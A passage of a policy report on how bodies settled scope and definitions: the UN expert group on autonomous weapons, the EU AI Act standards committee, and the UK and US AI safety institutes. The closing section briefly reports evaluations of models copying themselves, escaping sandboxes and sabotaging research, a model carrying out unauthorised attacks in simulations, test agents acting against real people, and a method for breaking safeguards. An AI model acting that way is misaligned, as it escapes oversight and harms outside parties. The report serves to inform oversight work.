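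In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to "consider and formulate" the elements of a possible instrument. The group had to agree on them by consensus, and the parties left open what kind of instrument it would be (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). An element is a possible provision, such as a prohibition or a duty to test. The instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or something in between. The group had to report to the review conference in November 2026.

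Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group for the whole period. After hearing states' proposals in early 2024, he combined them into a single draft, which he called a rolling text because he kept revising it. Delegations then argued about its wording instead of making general speeches. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes a text divided into boxes by subject, so that a dispute over one did not have to stop work on the others.

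Several features of the method made it easier for states to agree. The text offered a "characterization" of the weapons, which suggests a working description, rather than a "definition", which suggests a treaty clause. States did not yet have to say whether the result would bind anyone. Agreement on each part was also provisional until the group agreed on the whole, so a delegation could accept a sentence about what an autonomous weapon is without knowing what duties would attach to it, and still withdraw its consent later.

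The same features also created problems for later. The mandate postponed the question of legal force to the review conference, much as New York's council had done with disclosure. In den Bosch kept strictly to this arrangement, telling delegates in March 2026 that he did not plan to discuss what should happen after the group finished, according to a United Nations transcript. Because each agreement was provisional, any state could also reopen any paragraph in the final week.

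The group had 30 days of formal meetings, ten in each year from 2024 to 2026. At the start of the last five days, In den Bosch told delegates that they had the room for 30 more hours. If the other weeks were as long, the formal sessions came to about 180 hours:

180 hours × 60 / 128 parties ≈ 84 minutes per party

Even if the chair and the observers had stayed silent, each party could have spoken for less than an hour and a half in three years. This is one reason the chair relied heavily on informal consultations between sessions.

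Support for the text grew before it was complete. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states, calling the text a "work in progress" but good enough to start negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states held that view, by Automated Decision Research's count.

### The December 2025 characterization

The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text*, by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), has five parts, the first of which is the characterization. A note at the top states that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

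The opening words of the characterization limit it to the convention and to "these elements of an instrument". Those words are in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not settled. The limit would let a state accept the characterization in Geneva and reject it in another forum, or in a debate about police robots.

The next part of the definition describes the weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". An autonomous weapon can therefore include the sensors and software that direct a gun or missile. The words "functionally integrated" limit which components count as part of the weapon. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The station is not part of the weapon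 because the battery can fire without the data.

The combination must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target", where "engage" means attack. It needs all three abilities, so a radar that only identifies aircraft for a gunner to fire at does not qualify.

The system must also be able to do this "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". An operator who approves each shot is intervening, and one who switches the system on and walks away is not, but the wording is less clear about an operator who watches and could step in.

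Three sub-clauses follow:

- Clause A keeps a system within the characterization even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. Suppose an officer programs a drone to attack any tank of a certain model. Without this clause, a government could maintain that the officer had chosen the target and that the drone was not autonomous.
- Clause B deals with the word "lethal". A system does not escape because somebody can use it to destroy objects or to injure people without killing them.
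- Clause C leaves the characterization open to later modification, including "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

Clause C probably made the rest much easier to accept, because states with old air-defence guns could still hope for an exemption and others could hope for wider coverage. The result resembles a provisional definition, except that the group set no procedure or date for revising it.

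### The last week of the mandate

In den Bosch circulated a new version of the text in June 2026, a draft report in July and further suggestions in August, with informal consultations after each. He recounted this at the opening of the final session on 31 August, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). (Software produces these transcripts, which are not official records, so their wording may contain small errors.) He put the characterization, by then paragraph 25 of the draft report, first on the list for discussion. On Thursday, with a day and a half left, he asked delegations to leave it aside for the time being because he was still thinking about it. The group adopted the whole report late on Friday, 4 September.

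The final characterization drops the phrase "functionally integrated" and describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". In den Bosch told the group that the new phrase had the same meaning and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. Manufacturers design a launcher and a missile to function as one weapon, but in a modern network many sensors and computers can work together loosely, and the sensor that finds the target today may play no part tomorrow. He argues that under the new wording it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. States might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon, and he finds it unclear whether they intended this.

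The other large change is that the September version requires a system to be able to attack "in a way that results in loss of life", whereas the main sentence of the December version did not mention death. This looks narrower, but how much narrower depends on an explanation that In den Bosch read out on the last day. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that what a system is capable of is what matters. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. On that reading, a ship's gun built to stop missiles would count if it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft without an operator intervening.

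He also explained a new sentence about people who choose a "specific group of targets". Personnel who pick out a particular enemy formation when planning an attack have chosen the group themselves. If they name only a category, such as tanks, and the system decides which ones to attack, it still counts as an autonomous weapon. The distinction is sensible, but it may be hard to apply when a formation scatters or mixes with other vehicles. Colombia later asked that future work rest on these explanations as well as on the report.

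The rest of the text shrank during the week. On Thursday, In den Bosch removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing. The December version had said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is the language of treaties, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum for moving forward and warned against further cuts.

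More changes followed. When the parties met the next week to prepare for the review conference, Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and of "partly fundamental changes", which it said a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced at the last minute. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, records Austria's statement and similar regrets from other states. Cuba and Panama missed the references to ethics, and Mexico wanted firmer provisions on accountability and bias. Brazil said that the report no longer recognised a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, and the December text did contain one.

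Brazil also said that every earlier version had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability. That is not quite right. The December version used none of these words, though under it states were to make sure that commanders could anticipate and control a weapon's effects.

Turkey had reservations of the opposite kind. Before the adoption, it stated for the record that the elements created no new legal obligations, that "must" referred only to states' existing duties, and that "control" did not mean constant direct control by a person. Turkey understood the characterization as descriptive and as leaving future understandings open. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument. It was ready to join the consensus on those terms.

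Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating. Austria took the same view despite its complaints.

### The November 2026 review conference

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, which they wanted to finish by 2028. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC had called for a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

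Russia had already told the preparatory meeting that its position was unchanged. It considered existing humanitarian law fully applicable and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It also expected autonomous weapons to have advantages under that law and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September it had asked for several more years of work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions, because the group had run out of time on matters such as when a modified weapon needs a new review.

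Other states took positions between the two camps. India wanted the group to keep deliberating and to avoid stigmatising new technology. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. France was willing to negotiate but would consider something weaker if that could win consensus. Singapore warned that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build these weapons. Panama had tired of the talks and suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if the old mandate continued.

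The conference opened on 16 November, and a dispute over Russia's objection to the rights of observers disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia's grievance predated the conference. In August it had accepted the expert group's rules of procedure on condition that outside organisations did not politicise the work or accuse states, and it had insisted that this set no precedent for later meetings.

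*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Magnus Løvold publishes through Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, and some of his reporting from closed meetings is second-hand. By his account, the proposal changed as follows.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
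| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

Before the 2:00 version, supporters of a treaty had made their first concession, which was to stop insisting that it be legally binding. According to Løvold, Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations. None of the changes Løvold lists concerned the definition of an autonomous weapon.

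On 21 November the parties agreed that the expert group would spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument. The parties will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Some negotiators told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that the deal was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function.

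### How much the definition mattered

There is little sign that the September agreement brought the two camps closer on a treaty. This suggests that the lack of a definition, which Krafft and colleagues had blamed, was not the main obstacle in these talks. The United States praised the characterization, saying that agreement on one had "long eluded us", but in November it still preferred voluntary norms. Russia welcomed the report and kept its position. Turkey accepted the characterization but opposed the treaty it might serve.

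On the other side, the 42 states that spoke through Brazil had not been waiting for a definition either. They were ready to negotiate a year before the group settled the wording. The definition therefore seems to have made little difference to whether the most committed states in both camps wanted a treaty. Their deeper disagreement was about whether to accept new legal limits on weapons that some of them were developing. The consensus rule let the opponents hold out, and in the meantime only existing law applied.

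The definition still matters. The group agreed on it when it had few consequences, because it created no duties and states could still modify it. A government may accept a loose description under those conditions, then fight over every word once the description decides which of its own weapons a treaty covers. Sari expects the open questions to return in any future negotiations. The long search for wording may also have made a treaty harder to reach, if states became more attached to these weapons as they developed them, although reluctance to limit the weapons probably also slowed the talks.

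Judged against its mandate, the group has a much better record than New York. It had to formulate elements by consensus, and it did so on time with the September text. The agreed elements cover the characterization, human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility for what the weapons do. In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". Germany's delegate, who would have liked more in it, said that substantive consensus had become rare in Geneva. The United States said the characterization had taken so long because the technology kept changing and the group had to avoid including too much or too little.

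That defence is fair for the three years of the rolling text, when the group worked on the boundary and everything else at the same time. It is harder to apply to the whole period since 2014. In the next two years the group will have a description to work from, but if it starts drafting binding duties, states will have a much stronger reason to reopen paragraph 25.

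## The European committee writing standards for the AI Act

The Geneva group described autonomous weapons before anyone knew what duties would depend on the description. The committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act started from duties and a definition of an AI system that legislators have already set, and it has to work out how a company can show that it complies. Its disputes over scope have therefore been about whose risk a standard should address, which international documents the committee can reuse, and which of its own drafts should cover what. The committee missed its deadline of 31 August 2025, and the first of its standards gained legal effect more than 13 months later.

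### Ten subjects and a legal presumption

CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the European Commission formally asked them to write standards, in standardisation request M/593. The Commission revised the request once the Act was final. The revised request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects, all concerning high-risk systems: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules).

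Harmonised standards are voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow them. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, without specifying what to measure. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, points out that demonstrating compliance without this presumption is more complex and costs more. Makers of radio equipment faced this problem under the EU's cybersecurity rules. Until the relevant standards gained recognition in 2025, nearly all of these companies had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of assessing their own products.

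A working group of experts writes the first drafts. Once the group agrees on a text, CEN and CENELEC open a consultation called the Enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body, and the national bodies vote. The working group then deals with the comments, and the national bodies accept or reject the revised text in a Formal Vote. An accepted standard is then ratified and published, but it has no legal effect until the Commission has compared it with the Act and cited it.

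European Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers, without a vote. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that these officials can explain the law and warn that a draft will fail the final check, but cannot dictate its technical content. The checklist for that check makes drafting difficult because a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices while avoiding interpretation of the law.

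### Whose risk a standard addresses

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the standards are supposed to reduce risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Many international standards use the word differently. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guide to risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation that applies the guide.

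The two meanings can lead to different decisions about the same fault. Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants, and a fault makes it reject 200 qualified people a year (the numbers are invented). The company estimates a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost it €1 million, an expected loss of €20,000, while a repair would cost €60,000. If the company considers only its own finances, it should leave the fault alone. Under the Act, it must first consider the harm to the 200 people, however unlikely they are to sue.

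Real international standards are less crude than this example. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI and includes an assessment of the effects on individuals and society. But the Commission examined whether a company could use the standard to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, and ruled it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the two management systems.

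In its May 2023 request, the Commission had already asked for standards that would help minimise risks to safety and fundamental rights, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. Following that instruction was harder, because European product standards traditionally cover things an engineer can test, such as whether a machine guard keeps fingers away from a blade, and discrimination has no comparable test that everyone accepts. The standard writers would have to make what the Ombudsman called "broader discretionary choices" about how systems should protect people's rights. The European Commission (2025) had acknowledged in January that bringing fundamental rights into a product safety law might appear to be a new challenge.

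New York's task force faced the same difficulty when it recommended comparing errors between groups without deciding how large a difference was too large. A European standard can hardly leave that decision to a future office, because the Commission wants criteria that an assessor can verify objectively. Debating the meaning of "risk" was therefore only partly a dispute about scope for JTC 21, since it was also part of the substantive work of writing the standard.

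### Which international documents the committee could adopt

Adopting an international text saves drafting time and spares companies from following one standard in Europe and another elsewhere. The Act encourages CEN and CENELEC to take existing international standards into account. However, the revised request allows them to base a harmonised standard on an ISO or IEC text only if that text is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions.

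JTC 21 still relied on ISO and IEC to lead drafts on how a system should record events, on statistical methods for testing the robustness of neural networks, and on evaluating language-processing software. These documents mostly concern techniques, which depend less on whose interests a company is supposed to protect. A management system standard is harder to adopt from elsewhere because it sets a company's priorities.

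For quality management, for example, JTC 21 wrote a new standard, EN 18286, around Article 17 of the Act. It also began adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard. The two standards differ in the following ways.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Organisations that provide or use AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
| Main purpose | Managing AI responsibly in line with the organisation's objectives | Meeting the Act's quality management requirements |
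| Presumption of conformity with Article 17 | No | Yes, since October 2026 |

A company already organised around ISO/IEC 42001 can keep using it, but doing so gives the company no presumption of conformity with the Act. This arrangement kept both meanings of risk in use, in separate documents.

### How the drafts divide the work

The ten subjects overlap. If software that ranks job applicants makes mistakes, the error rate falls under accuracy. If most of the mistakes affect women, the training data may be the cause. Risk management covers deciding whether the remaining harm is acceptable, transparency covers telling employers about it, and quality management covers correcting it after release. Two standards that include the same requirement may contradict each other, and a requirement that each group of drafters expects another to include will be left out.

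The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and named three main problems: the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and the structure and scope of the individual documents. The last two are about boundaries. The Commission also asked JTC 21 to explain how its standards related to one another. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the committee responded by preparing another document, an overview of the other standards that would contain no requirements of its own.

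The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 11* (2025), which a JTC 21 task group reviews, reports that the committee approved new scopes in autumn 2025 for the two parts of a draft called the AI trustworthiness framework. Part 1 would cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 would cover accuracy and robustness. Both were intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

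The draft on risk management changed more slowly. By November 2025 its working group had dealt with requests to reconsider the definitions and general requirements, and was moving on to the clause describing the risk management process. A month later the group was finishing its review of more than 400 such requests and was also reviewing the scope to clarify which organisations the standard applied to, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 12* (2025). To save time, it had put aside contributions to a catalogue of risks, which was to become a separate project in 2026. The group returned to the scope after settling much of what those organisations would have to do, which may be sensible because it is easier to decide who should follow a requirement once its wording is known.

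Other groups found similar problems in deciding what their documents should cover. Members of JTC 21's forum for technical coherence looked for terms that different drafts used inconsistently and worked through examples to decide which standard should contain a given provision.

### Why the standards were late

These disputes certainly took time, but the committee had several other reasons to be late. One was that for much of the period it was writing standards for an unfinished law. The Commission issued the first request on 22 May 2023, and the revised deadline of 31 August 2025 was 832 days later. The Act's final text is dated 13 June 2024, day 388:

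388 / 832 ≈ 0.47

Even with the extension, nearly half the available time had passed before the experts had the final requirements. The revised request followed in June 2025, only 69 days before its own deadline. The delay probably did little to slow the drafting, since the ten subjects had not changed and the experts had kept working under the first request.

The Commission's reviews also cannot explain all of the delay, because CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024, five months before the Commission examined all the drafts. Its later checks did add work. In late 2025 the drafters of the cybersecurity standard were rewriting it comprehensively because the Commission had found that their version would not qualify for citation. Without that check, they might have finished sooner and then had the standard rejected.

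Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, limited resources, and the need for agreement in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. He also notes that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established state of the art. But he compares the delay with those in other industries, such as cement, where the revision of Europe's main standard has taken more than a decade. These comparisons weaken the case for a cause specific to AI.

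At the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission representatives blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission had some reason to favour this explanation, since it had issued the requests and reviewed the drafts. But CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, and in December 2025 the group working on dataset quality still had no working draft. ETUC reported that the group needed more contributions.

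Industry influence is harder to assess, partly because people disagree about how many members represent industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21, including 54 who represented companies and 24 who represented consultancies (Euronews, 2025). By its count, these two groups made up 55% of the committee and civil society 9%. The Commission cited a survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness that put civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" at more than half of the experts.

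The two results may be easier to reconcile than they look. If the 24 consultants counted as independents, the share of members outside companies would be

(143 − 54) / 143 ≈ 0.62

That is only a guess about how the survey classified people, but it shows why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, led the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so large companies did not run every part of the committee.

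Even a high share of company members in JTC 21 would not show that they wanted delay. The company in the earlier bargaining example gained from every month without a rule. But while the Act's dates were fixed, delaying a standard would not have postponed a company's legal duty, and would have removed the easiest way to comply with it. Companies could still have slowed the work by competing over whose methods the standard would favour, the kind of conflict Simcoe measured among internet engineers.

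The drafts give some evidence that boundary disputes were not the main cause of delay across the committee. The quality management standard was the first to finish despite a serious dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, while the draft on datasets was among the slowest, with no comparable conflict that outsiders know of. However, the quality management group may have finished first because the Commission had settled its dispute for it and because industry has decades of experience with quality management. The 400 requests on risk management also suggest that disagreement about the text could create a great deal of work, although only some of them concerned definitions or scope.

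The causes also reinforced one another. A small group of experts takes longer over each disagreement, a late law leaves more to disagree about, and the Commission's reviews brought disputes over scope into the open. In New York, public hearings let observers estimate what share of the time went to the definition. JTC 21's agendas and minutes are confidential, so outsiders cannot do the same or separate the boundary disputes from the other causes of the delay.

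### The decision to skip the Formal Vote

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards that supervise CEN and CENELEC postponed new projects unconnected with the Commission's request. At a meeting on 14–16 October, they adopted a package of measures they called exceptional, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft that passed Enquiry to be published without a Formal Vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

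Under the usual procedure, a national body can support a draft in the Enquiry, point out a defect, and check whether the working group has corrected it before voting again. Under the exception, JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version of the standard, which it is supposed to start immediately after the current one is published. For example, a national body might vote for a draft on accuracy but comment that one of its tests gives misleading results for small groups of people. If the draft passes the Enquiry, the standard can be published with that test in it. If the Commission then cites the standard, companies could rely on the test until the next version replaces it.

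ETUC reported that some experts in the working groups raised concerns about the decisions, but it did not detail their arguments. The measures could weaken consensus. The second vote was the members' chance to reject a text that ignored their comments, and limiting the drafting group to people who are already active favours organisations that can afford to send someone to every meeting.

The chair of JTC 21 responded to the experts with an implementation plan that, according to ETUC, took their concerns into account. CEN-CENELEC defended the package as temporary and said the boards had consulted the EU-funded organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests. It added that the working groups would still see each draft and make final comments, and that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone. The Commission supported the measures at the Copenhagen meeting.

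That reply is persuasive about members who oppose a draft outright, since a draft that gets a negative Enquiry vote still cannot skip the Formal Vote. It is less persuasive about members who support a standard but have found a mistake in it, because they have to trust the Commission to catch the mistake before citation, or JTC 21 to return to it promptly after the deadline. The bargaining example suggests that the exception does have an advantage, since a member who wants a perfect text, or just a later one, can no longer use the period before a final vote to hold up the other members.

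### The standards by December 2026

EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced its publication, does not mention whether the members held a Formal Vote. The dates of adoption and citation below come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The working group agrees on the draft unanimously | 14 October 2025 | |
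| The Enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 | 100 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 | 171 |
| The Commission's citation takes effect | 14 October 2026 | 94 |

A draft that every expert in the working group agreed on still needed exactly a year to gain legal effect. For a standard still in dispute in late 2025, the remaining steps alone could take much of 2026.

The legal effect of EN 18286 is more modest than CEN-CENELEC implied when it announced that the standard "changes everything". The standard gives companies a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and it supports a presumption of conformity with Article 17. A company that follows it must still show by other means that its system is accurate, secure and fair enough to meet the rest of the Act.

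The other standards were well behind at the end of 2025, according to ETUC's account of the committee's work and plans.

| Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Experts finishing the draft and reviewing its scope |
| Datasets and bias | Working drafts expected by early 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry planned for January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
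| Cybersecurity | Experts rewriting the draft after the Commission's review |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned by February 2026 |

None of them had moved ahead of EN 18286 by July 2026, when CEN-CENELEC still described support for risk management, cybersecurity and logging as forthcoming. The Commission had the power to write specifications itself but told the Ombudsman in February that it did not plan to do so and might issue guidance instead. The delay also affected the law. Legislators referred to the late standards in the opening recitals of the 2026 regulation that changed the Act's timetable (available on EUR-Lex).

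### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission had not done enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to have consultants declare whom they represented. CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents to outsiders, and in their code of conduct they ask participants not to reveal who else took part or whom they work for.

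The Commission replied that it did not hold a list of affiliations. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge that the committee needs. Losing that knowledge is a good reason to let those companies take part, but a much weaker reason to withhold their names.

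In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work. She wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that access to agendas, minutes and the list of members remained unresolved. The EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but it had not decided whether this extended to documents from the drafting process.

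Anjinho's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed their standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. The Commission had argued during the inquiry that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose rules of procedure are internal matters. Anjinho still encouraged it to use the means it has to make those procedures more transparent, and she added suggestions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made the request public on 27 November.

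## Safety institutes and scientific panels whose scope governments set

The European standards committee needed more than a hundred experts to agree on the scope of its documents. A safety institute avoids this problem because a minister can change its scope in a single speech, as ministers did with the British and American institutes in 2025. The British institute lost one subject, bias, and went on to publish more than before. The American institute lost far more, including its director and some of its freedom to publish, but most of those losses had little to do with scope. Staff may have argued about priorities in private, but no publicly known dispute over scope held up either institute's work.

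### The UK institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute opened on 2 November 2023 and was the first in the world, according to the UK government. In the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked it to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI and to concentrate on the most capable systems. The institute would not regulate anyone, certify a model as safe or decide whether a company could release it. No company's legal duties therefore depended on the institute's scope, which removed the first of the five causes of a stall.

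The department listed four priorities for the first evaluations: capabilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society (including biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of human control.

On 14 February 2025 the UK's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would gain a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, the interior ministry. In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

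Kyle was close to right in practice, although those statements conflict on paper because the founding scope included discrimination. The institute, which uses the abbreviation AISI for both its names, lists about 25 blog posts from the year before the change, and none of their titles or summaries mentions an evaluation of bias. Its first test results, in May 2024, covered cyber-attacks, chemistry, biology, safeguards and the abilities of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Its published work matches the four original priorities as follows.

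| Priority set in 2023 | Examples before the renaming | Examples after it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Cyber, chemical and biological tests of leading models | Cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 |
| Effects on society | A study of whether people want AI to behave like a person | Studies of persuasion, advice to voters and productivity at work |
| Safeguards | Principles for evaluating protections against misuse | An automated method for breaking the strongest protections |
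| Loss of control | Plans for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Tests of whether models can copy themselves, escape a sealed environment or sabotage research |

So Kyle removed bias from the institute's scope but left much of its work on society in place. The institute also published more after the renaming, with about 70 posts in 20 months, or three to four a month, compared with about two a month before. This is a crude measure of productivity, because some posts only announce a partnership or a grant, and an institute that is hiring should publish more anyway. Still, a body that had lost its mandate would be unlikely to publish this much. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. It also disclosed that agents in its own tests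 had acted against real people and organisations.

### The US institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its early plans covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. It and the UK institute tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published both evaluations in late 2024. It also drafted guidelines for developers.

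On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Its new focus would be "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Lutnick added foreign influence exerted through other countries' AI systems. CAISI would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025).

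At first this looked like the British change. The center kept testing models, and it published an evaluation of systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek and papers on how to measure AI reliably. Its serious troubles began in 2026, almost a year after it received the new remit.

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as the center's head. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives this sequence and attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The publishing ban may have been meant to be temporary. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*,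 citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials ordered a pause while the government implemented a new executive order on AI.

Members of both parties objected. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd called for the center to resume publishing its evaluations (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked Lutnick why the center had no permanent leader and no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

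The center continued to publish, though. NIST lists evaluations of three Chinese models released between June and August 2026, and the center later issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. In July the center again worked with the UK institute, testing one of the three models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and they published their results a week after its release. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5 (CAISI, 2026).

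The center's published tests of Chinese systems include American models only for comparison. Since 2024 the center has therefore published less rather than stopped entirely, but this is arguably worse for domestic oversight, because the public can read its tests of Chinese systems and not its tests of the most capable American ones. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that testing continued. In this case the government restricted the center's power to report, which is a separate part of its mandate from its scope.

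By October the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an informal version of this arrangement and mentions staff departures. Critics told the AP that the White House could soften or bury findings that the industry disliked. Others expected that working closer to the president would bring the center more attention and money.

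It could use the money. The Associated Press puts the center's annual budget at $10 million, an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer counts about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year government loan, and describes British funding as almost six times as large. The two estimates imply similar figures for the UK:

8 × $10 million = $80 million

6 × $15 million = $90 million

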